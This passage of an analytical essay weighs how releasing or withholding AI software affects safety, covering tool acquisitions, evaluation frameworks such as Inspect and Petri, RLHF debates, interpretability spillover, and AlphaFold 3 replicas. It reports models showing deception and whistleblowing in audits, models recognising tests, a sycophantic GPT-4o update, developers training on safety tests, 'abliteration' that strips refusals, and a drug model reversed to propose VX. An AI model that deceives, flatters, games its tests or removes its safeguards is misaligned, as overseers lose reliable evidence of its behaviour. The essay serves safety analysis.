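Nvidia couldn't withdraw the open-source licences on code already published, so a promise of openness adds little protection for that code. Its future decisions matter more, such as how quickly Transformers supports a new AMD chip or which processor the website recommends for running a model. Nvidia could favour its own hardware in these decisions while keeping all the code open.

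The PyTorch study suggests how rival chip makers might respond. They have more reason to fear hold-up from Nvidia than they had from Meta, which didn't sell AI chips. If they contribute less to Transformers and llama.cpp, support for their hardware will get worse even if Nvidia treats them fairly. Nvidia could reduce rivals' fear of hold-up by giving the projects to a foundation with an independent board.

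Nvidia had made a similar purchase in December 2025, when it bought SchedMD, the main developer of Slurm. Slurm is an open-source program that decides which jobs run on which machines in a computing cluster, and many AI developers use it for training. Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open source and "vendor-neutral", meaning it would still support other makers' hardware. This promise is more useful than one of openness alone because it covers future control of the software as well as access to it.

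AI laboratories have also been buying the makers of programming tools. In December 2025 Anthropic bought Bun, which Claude Code runs on. Bun's announcement promised that the software would keep its MIT licence and that the same team would continue to develop it in public. Although the promise about openness held, the Rust rewrite five months later made the main version a very different program. Users kept the right to copy and develop the old Zig version, but the licence gave them no vote on the rewrite.

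SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought the code editor Cursor in 2026. In response, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI can do this because Cursor reaches the models over the internet. Cursor is proprietary but grew out of VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor. Microsoft cannot withdraw the code that Cursor copied, but it kept some control through closed-source additions to VS Code. In 2025, its extension for C and C++ stopped working in Cursor and other editors based on VS Code.

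### Commercial motives and selective release

A developer who withholds a tool for safety reasons may gain little time if a company would profit from publishing something similar. Suppose a university group has a faster attention kernel for Nvidia's chips and decides not to release it. Nvidia has the engineers to write its own and a reason to publish it, because it sells more chips when such kernels are free. If this cuts the replacement time from 12 months to three, withholding the kernel gains less than a day and a half instead of about five days, using the earlier illustrative figures (users who make 30% of frontier progress and work 5% faster).

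Companies may not have a commercial reason to release a free substitute for every private tool. If a frontier laboratory released its system for coordinating a huge training run, it would help its closest rivals and might have nothing to sell alongside the software. Other developers with similar systems have the same reason to keep theirs private, so withholding such software could delay outsiders for longer. Someone deciding whether to publish a tool would benefit from asking which companies would make money if it were free, as well as which could write it.

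Companies can also change their minds. Meta might not have started PyTorch if a foundation had controlled it from the beginning, and outside contributors to Google's TensorFlow were already losing interest before Meta transferred PyTorch to a foundation. Somebody is more likely to publish a substitute when several companies have a reason to do so.

Those who control the main version of a tool can also influence how people use it. For example, in version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's maintainers changed the standard function for loading saved models so that it rejects the commands that older weight files can contain, unless the user turns the protection off. The code stayed open, and most users became safer without having to learn about the problem.

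Defaults work well against accidents because most people leave them alone. They do little to stop someone who wants to cause harm, because that person can change the setting, use an old version or make a fork. Maintainers also have to persuade whoever pays them to accept a new default. PyTorch's users wanted protection from malicious files, so changing the default to protect them served nearly everyone's interests. A board made up mostly of companies that sell chips and cloud computing would be much harder to persuade if the new default made large training runs slower or harder to start.

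## Releasing software to make AI safer or to gain time

Anyone can publish a new tool, whereas only the maintainers of an established library can change its defaults. In 2022 a reader of Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell's summary proposed looking for areas where publishing particular software would make AI safer or delay artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). The reader also suggested steering developers towards narrow and simple models, and asked which traits of software determine whether it raises or lowers risk.

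Another reader wanted to add safety techniques to popular open-source libraries. That would reduce the "alignment tax", the extra effort or expense of building a safe system instead of the most convenient one.

### Differential technology development

The 2022 proposal applies an older idea to software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned it into a principle for governments, research funders and companies, recommending that they influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before the dangers they protect against.

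Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of protective technology. Safety technology modifies the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does with a coal-fired power station. Defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Substitute technology offers similar benefits with less risk, as solar panels do compared with coal power. In AI, a library for training models to refuse dangerous requests would be safety technology, a program that finds security holes before attackers do would be defensive technology, and a narrow model that replaces a general one would be substitute technology.

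The order of inventions is often a matter of chance. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, which could have spared the Americas their worst epidemics. He puts more hope in speeding up protective technology than in stopping dangerous technology, because bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap, useful and easy to copy. The United States tried to limit the spread of encryption software in the 1990s and largely failed.

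Most AI software helps capability research as well as safety research, so it matters which of them gains more time. The earlier formula for the direct gain, s × g × L, gives a rough comparison. Suppose the users of a new tool do 40% of the relevant safety research and work 10% faster with it, and a substitute would have taken a year. Safety research gets ahead by 0.4 × 0.1 × 12 = 0.48 months, or about 15 days. If the tool also makes the people responsible for 30% of frontier progress 0.5% faster, the frontier moves forward by 0.018 months, or about 13 hours. The tool would have to speed those people up by more than 13% before the frontier gained as much as safety research. (All these inputs are invented.)

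The comparison assumes that the extra safety research produces something developers adopt. It also leaves out protections that take time to put in place, such as new laws. Lawmakers would have 13 fewer hours to pass them, with no offsetting benefit.

### Three ways a release could help

One way to make AI safer is to release software that makes a safety method so easy to adopt that it becomes the default. The method has to work, and someone has to build it into software that developers already use. Developers then have to leave it on, and the model has to stay safe when later users modify it. A library only makes the method easier to set up. If the method also makes the model slower or less useful, the library doesn't remove that part of the alignment tax. The clearest successes so far, such as the safetensors format and PyTorch's safer loading function, are in ordinary computer security.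 They place almost no burden on users, but they don't make a model behave any better.

A release can also help people do safety research. For this to make AI safer, researchers have to adopt the tool and learn something they wouldn't have learned otherwise, and a developer has to respond by retraining a model, adding a safeguard or postponing a launch. Downloads and citations are evidence only of adoption, so a tool with five users inside a laboratory may have done more to prevent a bad launch than one with a million downloads.

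The third possibility is to release software that draws effort towards narrower systems. This works only if the software is good enough to attract people who would otherwise have worked on more general AI, and if nobody else takes their place.

Each of these plans depends on several things going right. If a plan has four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, it has about a 13% chance of working.

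### Inspect

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, released *Inspect*, a free framework for evaluating language models. An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that has the model attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results, sometimes using a second model. Inspect can also test agents that write and run programs. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it can confine their code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's machine.

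The UK AI Security Institute says that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its companion tools. METR and Epoch AI, at least, both run evaluations in Inspect. In June 2026 the institute also published an Engineering Playbook with more of the software behind its tests, partly to make good evaluation easier for others.

The institute's testing has changed some products. Its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had made engineering fixes, changed its enforcement and further trained its safety filters in response to the institute's reports on ChatGPT's agent.

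However, the institute would have had Inspect even without releasing it. Evidence that the release helped would be a case in which outsiders used Inspect because it was free, found a problem they would otherwise have missed, and persuaded a developer to fix it. Companies rarely publish enough detail to identify such a case. It is clearer that the release has saved evaluators from each writing their own framework and made it easier for them to repeat one another's tests.

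### Petri

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates a different kind of test. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates any tools needed, and tries over many turns to draw out bad behaviour from the model under test. A third model scores the transcript for problems such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. In 2022 the second reader knew of no open-source implementation of a published method for using one language model to attack another, and Petri comes close to filling that gap.

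In the first trial of Petri, Anthropic's researchers ran 111 starting instructions on 14 leading models. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the models showed deception and whistleblowing, among other behaviours. By then, Anthropic had used Petri on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a joint project with OpenAI.

If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour during the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 scenarios. It also mentioned that the UK AI Security Institute had used the tool in its research. Version 3.0 went further with an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

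In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit evaluator. The transfer probably matters more for Petri than it would for an ordinary software library, because a laboratory may hesitate to test its models with a tool that a competitor controls. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

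Regular use to assess new models is better evidence than downloads, but it doesn't show that a bad result ever delayed a launch or changed a model's training. Anthropic could also have used Petri without releasing it, so the benefit of the release comes from other people's use, and much less is public about that.

### TransformerLens and the evaluation harness

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, created TransformerLens in 2022. A typical experiment with it is activation patching. To find where a model handles the location of the Eiffel Tower, a researcher runs the model on a sentence about the tower and on the same sentence with the Colosseum substituted. TransformerLens can copy one layer's intermediate values from the first run into the second. If the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, that layer carries the relevant information.

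Many academic papers and courses use the library, but it's less clear that their findings reach people who make decisions about AI. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) argues that fields such as medical AI make too little use of interpretability findings because nobody can certify that they are valid. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but couldn't be compared, because their methods were inconsistent. A shared library removes some differences between experiments, but researchers still have to choose what to measure.

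Hobbyists have used TransformerLens to remove safeguards from open models, which safety researchers wouldn't have wanted. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that 13 open chat models relied largely on a single direction in their internal activations when they refused a request, and that removing this direction from the weights removed most of the refusals. Programmers soon put the method into notebooks built on TransformerLens and published "abliterated" versions of popular models. The finding also helped safety researchers by showing how shallow these safeguards were, but exploiting the weakness took much less effort than designing a better safeguard.

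EleutherAI's evaluation harness, which Linåker and colleagues list among the products of grassroots AI projects, was designed to make comparisons between models fairer. For a multiple-choice question, it can calculate how likely the model is to produce each option and treat the most likely one as its answer. Small choices in such code can change scores substantially. In 2023, Hugging Face found that the largest LLaMA model scored about 64% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the test's original code but 49% with the version of the harness then in use. The original code compared the probabilities of the options' letters, while the harness compared the probabilities of their full text.

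Most of the harness's tests measure ability, so it helps developers who want a stronger model at least as much as those who want a safer one.

### When developers train on the tests

Publishing a safety test lets developers train on it. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, call this "leaking the alignment test set" and recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve. If developers train a model until it passes every known test for deception, passing no longer indicates whether the model deceives people in ways the tests don't cover.

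This has already happened with public benchmarks. Hugging Face used EleutherAI's harness to run a popular leaderboard for open models. When it replaced the leaderboard's tests in June 2024, it said that some developers had trained on the test questions or on very similar ones. It named GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A model can learn the approved answers to TruthfulQA without becoming more truthful about anything else.

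Developers can also copy a test's format to make training tasks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix real faults in open-source programs. In December 2024, a different group of researchers published SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 similar tasks for training agents, and used it to improve their agents' scores on SWE-bench. A test with an automatic scorer is easy to adapt this way because it already has most of what reinforcement learning needs, and the developer only has to use the score as the reward.

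The evidence is weaker for tests of deception like those Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, and they presented their concern as a warning rather than a documented case. Petri's auditor improvises each conversation, so developers can't simply have a model memorise the answers. They could still train a model to score well with Petri's judge. This might improve the model's behaviour, but the scores would no longer be an independent check.

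### TRL and training from human feedback

TRL, a library maintained by Hugging Face, is the hardest of these tools to classify. It began as a tool for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers x₁ and x₂ to the same prompt. A "reward model" r learns to give the preferred answer a higher score by minimising

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

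where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. With the scores reversed, it is 1.31. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise the average of

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability before this training began. The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from where it started, and β sets how strongly.

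Neither formula refers to safety. The model learns to give whichever answer the people doing the comparisons prefer, whether that is a polite refusal to provide a recipe for a poison or the recipe itself. In October 2023, for example, Hugging Face's own researchers used TRL to train a small model called Zephyr with DPO, a simpler method that learns directly from comparisons. They took their comparisons from GPT-4 instead of people. They found that removing the safety training built into their data raised the model's benchmark score and made it more helpful, but warned that the model would probably produce harmful text on request.

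Preference training makes models much more useful, and so easier to sell. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Preference training can also make a model worse in ways that users like at first. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

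TRL probably did little to speed up frontier AI development. OpenAI had already trained language models from human feedback by 2019 with its own code, and outsiders can now choose between TRL and several similar libraries. TRL has mainly let more people do this kind of training, including safety researchers who want to study it. Although it began with human feedback, it now also helps spread advanced reasoning capabilities, as when Hugging Face used it in Open-R1, its attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model.

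### Christiano and his critics

A larger dispute concerns the research behind TRL. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to make AI safer. He defends that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

He mainly argues that researchers have to build a basic solution before they can work productively on harder problems. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. More ambitious safety methods, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges, need the same technique. A working system also lets researchers observe its failures instead of only predicting them.

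Christiano also thinks RLHF had little commercial effect at first, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers. As human feedback became more valuable, he thinks, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it anyway. He doesn't think holding it back would have gained much useful time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed what it could do. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so time gained early is worth less.

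His main critic in the comments pointed to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT two months earlier. The critic argued that training with human feedback was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the extra investment in AI at about $10 billion. He also doubted that others would soon have developed the method, since the only other laboratory with a similar system was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI.

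Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than people knew existed. He and the critic disagreed less than they had thought. The critic put annual AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to 16. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days.

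The available comparisons didn't settle how much of ChatGPT's success was due to human feedback. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003, a similar model, with full RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference between them, though another participant found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the older model. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed had no RLHF and considered too badly behaved to be commercially viable. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

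One suggestion from the same discussion, which fits both comparisons, is that RLHF may do little to improve a model's best answers but a lot to prevent its worst ones. A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot worries most about the worst answers. If that is right, RLHF sped up commercial AI because it made models better behaved, and a researcher could hardly have gained the safety benefit without the commercial one.

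Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues more broadly that much alignment research speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities, and that others can easily reuse its techniques to build models with fewer safeguards. Zephyr and the abliterated models support the second claim. The first depends on how soon someone else would have developed the same techniques. For RLHF, Christiano seems to have the better argument, because its commercial value was large enough that several companies would probably have developed it within a few years. The research could still have sped up progress by weeks or months.

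### Publishing interpretability research

Interpretability research could also cause capability spillover, where safety work helps make AI more capable. One might expect less spillover from it than from human feedback, which was always likely to make models more useful, because interpretability research aims only to understand them. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest three ways it could happen: an attempt to make a model easier to understand could directly make it more capable, a finding could inspire someone else to design a better model, or interpretability tools could help engineers test their changes faster.

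They knew of no examples of direct improvements, but they knew of two cases of inspiration. Both began with Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. For instance, after "Mr Dursley ... Mr", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely.

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used this finding to improve state-space models, an alternative to attention in which computation grows roughly as N log N, instead of N², where N is the length of the text. They tested existing state-space models on tasks based on induction heads, found that the models did badly, and designed a new layer, H3, that could do the tasks. Hyena, another alternative to attention, followed in 2023 and also drew on the induction-head research. Hobbhahn and Chan report that the researchers confirmed this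 influence.

H3 has had a lasting influence, though in 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that either design would matter much. Mamba, introduced later that year, borrowed part of its structure from H3, and Tri Dao helped lead both projects. NVIDIA and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It's hard to say how much difference the interpretability work made, because research on state-space models was already under way and designers of language models had long used tests of memory and copying.

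*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives another example. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the close study of attention with many fundamental improvements, and mentions attention sinks. These are tokens, usually the first few in a text, that receive a lot of attention whatever they mean. They arise because attention weights must add up to 1, so a part of the model with nothing relevant to attend to still has to attend to something. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give it another option by adding a learned number b:

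weightᵢ = e^(sᵢ)/(e^b + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)).

If four tokens all have a score of 0 and b is 3, together they receive only 17% of the attention instead of 100%. This is a clear case of research on a model's internals improving a major laboratory's design. But the best-known study of attention sinks was an attempt to make models generate long texts efficiently, so this example isn't spillover from safety research.

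The spillover in the induction-head case came from a published idea rather than from a tool like TransformerLens. There appears to be no documented case of TransformerLens itself leading to a significantly more capable model, possibly because interpretability is still immature. Hobbhahn and Chan expect interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it becomes more useful for safety, so the lack of such cases so far is limited reassurance.

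Supporters of publication often argue that because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, one more insight adds little to the first field and a lot to the second. Opponents see the same imbalance as a reason not to publish, because more people are ready to use the insight to build stronger models. The supporters' argument seems better when capability researchers have many other ways to improve a model and hardly need this one. The opponents' argument is better when the insight is rare and removes an obstacle nobody else could get past.

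Hobbhahn and Chan think the decision whether to publish depends on the individual finding, and asked several researchers for their views. Nanda replied that choosing the right research matters more than that decision, and that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse the field. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, observed that many methods for making models more interpretable also make them perform worse, so capability researchers have little reason to adopt them.

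Another argument for releasing tools is that software keeps improving as outsiders use it, whereas an insight is complete once written down. If TransformerLens had stayed private, safety researchers would have missed years of such improvements, while a frontier laboratory could easily have written its own version.

### Drawing effort towards narrower systems

Nobody appears to have measured whether releasing a narrow tool draws people away from general AI, so the evidence for the third route is indirect. Convenience helped move researchers from TensorFlow to PyTorch, and Sandberg argues that whichever technology arrives first tends to attract investment and set standards. Good narrow tools can also remain popular for years. XGBoost is still a common choice for data in tables, and nnU-Net, a free program that configures itself to outline organs and tumours in medical scans, still competes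 well with newer designs.

Most people who use these tools already had a narrow problem to solve. A radiologist who adopts nnU-Net would not otherwise have built a general-purpose AI system. A release would gain time only if it drew researchers or money away from the frontier, where companies pursue general models because one product can serve many markets. A slightly more convenient library for narrow models would do little to change that incentive.

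A narrow tool can even make general AI more valuable, by complementing it instead of replacing it. An agent based on a language model can run other programs, so a free program that predicts protein structures gives the agent an ability its developers didn't have to train into it.

Narrow tools may still improve safety for those who use them. A hospital that needs to sort scans avoids many risks by choosing a program that can only sort scans, even if its choice doesn't affect frontier AI development. But narrow systems can also be dangerous. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported reversing the goal of a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' toxicity threshold, including the nerve agent VX.

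## Withholding, delaying or restricting software

Few people would want that reversed drug-discovery model on a public website. Most machine-learning software is a harder case, because the same library has thousands of harmless users and perhaps a few dangerous ones, and its developers can't tell them apart in advance. Developers can keep the code private, publish it later, or attach conditions to its use. The effect of these measures depends mainly on how easily other people can write the same software.

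### How openness can narrow a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers what would happen if AI developers were more open. He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code and research findings as soon as practicable.

He expects sharing code to help a little in the short run. People can copy software at almost no cost, so sharing it spreads existing techniques through the economy faster, but so much is already public that one more release makes only a small difference.

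Over several years, the effect of sharing on the pace of AI depends on why developers share. If a law or professional norm made every company publish, some would spend less on research because rivals could use the results for free. A single laboratory that chooses to publish discourages research by others much less, and it spares them from repeating its work. Bostrom thinks such voluntary releases probably speed up AI, though he mentions an economic model in which generous releases crowd out so much commercial research that growth slows.

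In the long run, he is concerned about how developers can keep very advanced AI under control and how to stop a small group from using it against everyone else's interests. He is less concerned that openness might make AI arrive sooner, because he expects a modest increase in openness to change the date only slightly. That agrees with the earlier estimates of days or weeks for a single release. He worries more about the gap between the leading developer and the next one.

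When everyone has the same code, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Bostrom gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months to design and test, and that nobody can start on until the rest of the system works. A laboratory with an eight-month lead could do this work and still launch first. If it had published a training library that saved its rivals three months, its lead would be five months, and it would have to choose between the safety work and staying ahead. (The eight and the three are invented.)

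The s × g × L formula does not include this effect. The leading laboratory already had the library, so publishing it might bring the frontier forward by a day or less while removing three months that the laboratory could have used to be cautious. Anyone judging a release therefore needs to estimate who would catch up, as well as how much sooner the best systems would arrive.

A developer with a narrow lead also risks losing it by using any safety measure that weakens its system. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer far ahead of its rivals could use without being overtaken. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one of them is reckless. If each of n developers independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% for three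 developers and 65% for ten.

This argument concerns the last stage before very advanced AI. Code published many years earlier will probably have spread by then anyway. Bostrom therefore thinks a project could share its work early and stop later, but he points out that a laboratory free to stop at any time has not really promised anyone a share in the results. OpenAI similarly became less open. It began in 2015 with openness in its name, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety.

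### The case for sharing

Bostrom also gives reasons why openness could make AI safer. A developer gets plenty of objective feedback about whether a system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so the developer can more easily be wrong about safety without noticing. Outsiders who can examine the system may correct such mistakes, and they have less to gain from an early launch. But he expects researchers to share most safety work in any case, so opening up everything else would mainly help capabilities.

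His preferred compromise is to be open about safety methods, risks, goals and plans, and more careful about technical details. A laboratory could publish its tests and safeguards while keeping its training code private. The dispute over RLHF suggests that safety methods are sometimes hard to separate from technical details, but the distinction is easy enough to make for software like Inspect.

Published code also helps scientists, who can check one another's work more reliably when they all use the same public software, as Brookings points out.

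Another argument for sharing is that it spreads power. When OpenAI was founded, Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but thinks the result depends on whether computing power or ideas are scarce. If computing power is scarce, open code leaves the advantage with whoever owns the most processors, mostly governments and large companies. If processors are plentiful and only one final idea is missing, open code could help a very small group take the lead, because it would not have to make all the earlier discoveries itself.

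The GPT-3 replications suggest that computing power is the tighter limit, at least so far. Open training software has therefore spread power among some dozens of well-funded organisations, which is much better than leaving it with two or three but far from giving it to everyone. Brookings is also sceptical that open code restrains the largest technology companies, since their advantage comes from private data and their large existing user bases.

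Bostrom doubts that AI systems would keep one another in check if there were many of them, as some people hope. One reason is that systems from different developers could all have the same flaw if the developers used the same code.

His argument about leads seems strongest for code that only the leading laboratory has, when that laboratory's next system might be dangerous. It is much weaker for a library whose equivalent every rival already has, and the benefits of outside checking can easily justify releasing such a library.

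### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is a good test of how long withheld code stays scarce, because several groups rebuilt it in public. The program predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published it in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, without the code or the weights. Outsiders could use a website that allowed ten predictions a day and didn't accept new drug-like molecules.

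Many biologists were angry, partly because AlphaFold 2's code had been open and others had built on it extensively. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that nobody could properly test the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. They expected it to take months to turn the published pseudocode (a semi-formal outline of the program) into working code. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. Retraction Watch covered the protest in *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). After more than 500 people had signed the letter, AlphaFold 3's developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

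Isomorphic Labs develops drugs, so there was an obvious commercial reason to keep the program private. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, says *Nature*'s editor-in-chief also appeared to suggest biosecurity as a reason. Its author found no statement from DeepMind giving that reason, only that the company had consulted 50 experts. Neither motive explains why Dunbrack couldn't have the code, since a reviewer can test a program in confidence.

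Other groups had meanwhile started to rebuild it:

| Model | Developer | Date | Time after the *Nature* paper | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | Late August 2024 | Under 4 months | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | 9 September 2024 | 4 months | Free website for any use; code non-commercial at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| AlphaFold 3's own code | Google DeepMind | 11 November 2024 | 6 months | Non-commercial; weights on application |
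| Boltz-1 | MIT | 20 November 2024 (preprint) | 6½ months | MIT licence, including training code and data |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (technical report) | 8 months | Apache 2.0 in a later version |

The replicas performed well. Baidu reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for proteins, nucleic acids and common drug-like molecules. On PoseBusters, a benchmark that measures how often a model places a drug-like molecule within two ångströms of its true position, Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reports 77% for its model and 76% for AlphaFold 3. With 428 test cases, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the result doesn't show that either model is more accurate. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues found in *Boltz-1* (2024) that their model was about as accurate as Chai-1. They couldn't compare it directly with AlphaFold 3 because they were still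 waiting for the weights they had requested from DeepMind.

These are mostly the developers' own tests. In FoldBench, a separate comparison from 2025, AlphaFold 3 was still the most accurate model on most tasks. Even so, laboratories had to wait only about four months for a model of roughly this quality that they could run on their own machines.

The delay for companies is harder to estimate. They could use Chai-1's website after four months, but the preprint *Chai-1* (2024) describes the downloadable code as non-commercial, so companies that wanted to run and retrain a model themselves had to wait six and a half months for Boltz-1. An immediate release by DeepMind might not have helped these companies much. When the code came out, Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues that it was for non-commercial use and that they would have to apply for the weights.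 The licence held companies back at least as much as the secrecy did, because if DeepMind had released the code in May on the same terms, they would still have needed someone to write a replica.

### Why a published method is hard to keep secret

DeepMind withheld the program but published its design, and most of what else was needed to reproduce it was already public. The Boltz-1 team started from the supplement to the *Nature* paper. It trained its model on the same public archive of protein structures that DeepMind had used, with the same cut-off date, and on about 270,000 predicted structures from an earlier open project. The US Department of Energy and a drug company, Genesis Therapeutics, provided the computing power.

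Secrecy therefore protected little more than the labour of writing and debugging the code. Ouyang reports in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1* that the work took four months and that PhD students did most of it. The preprint has 11 authors, including three lead developers, so the work took between one and four person-years if everyone worked on it full-time. Coding agents would probably make this work faster now. The team also seems to have started about ten weeks after the *Nature* paper came out, so part of the delay was the time it took somebody to decide that the job was worth doing.

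Wohlwend and colleagues thought some steps in the AlphaFold 3 paper were in a strange order and suspected that DeepMind had described them wrongly. They tried other orders on small models and kept the ones that worked best. With these and other changes, they trained Boltz-1 using about a quarter of the computing time that AlphaFold 3 had needed.

Exact copying was much harder. Drug Discovery Online (2025) reports that the developers of OpenFold3, another free replica, aimed to reproduce AlphaFold 3 faithfully. Their preview came out almost 18 months after the *Nature* paper, and *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* (Science News) reports that some differences remained because the published description left out details. Those differences matter to scientists who want to check DeepMind's results but not to people who only want a working program, so withholding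 the code did more to prevent scrutiny than to prevent use.

It also led several teams to do the same work, and some of the replicas had fewer restrictions than DeepMind's release. If DeepMind had offered commercial users reasonable terms in May, there might be fewer free competitors today.

### EleutherAI's restraint

EleutherAI, which had set out to replicate GPT-3, stopped at 20 billion parameters in February 2022. Some members said they didn't want to speed up the arrival of very advanced AI. It is hard to know how much this concern mattered, because the shortage of processors meant the group might not have been able to build a larger model anyway.

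Sid Black and colleagues argued in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that releasing their 20-billion-parameter model would add little to AI capabilities. They reasoned that the most aggressive developers already had stronger models, and that the most useful lesson from GPT-3 was that such a large model worked at all. They considered the code easy to replace because so many groups had already written their own. On this view, the release mainly helped researchers without much money, including those who studied safety.

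Others soon released larger models. Meta gave researchers OPT-175B in May 2022, three months after GPT-NeoX-20B. The Russian company Yandex published a 100-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 in June, BLOOM followed in July with 176 billion parameters, and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B in August. Even with enough processors, EleutherAI would have needed some months to train a model of GPT-3's size, so its version could hardly have come out much before these. Its restraint probably didn't delay the release of such models. EleutherAI couldn't have known this at the start of 2022, although it had good reason to suspect it, given how many companies were working on similar models.

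EleutherAI put its effort to good use in 2023 by releasing Pythia, a family of models with at most 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. It published 154 snapshots of each model from different points in training, so researchers can see when a model learns something. The most capable models of the time were far larger, so Pythia was more useful for studying language models than for trying to build the strongest one.

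### The developers of a deepfake tool

Frontier developers can build most tools for themselves, but people who misuse AI often can't. Control over code may therefore do more to prevent misuse than to slow frontier developers. *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) examines a difficult case through interviews with contributors to an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's.

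The usual method is simple. A program trains one network, the encoder E, to compress pictures of two people into a description of pose and expression. It also trains a separate decoder for each person to turn that description back into a face. To put Bob's face on Alice, it computes

new frame = D_Bob(E(frame))

for every frame of a video of Alice. This needs a few hundred pictures of each person and an ordinary gaming computer. Film-makers and satirists use such programs, but the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and found that 96% were non-consensual pornography.

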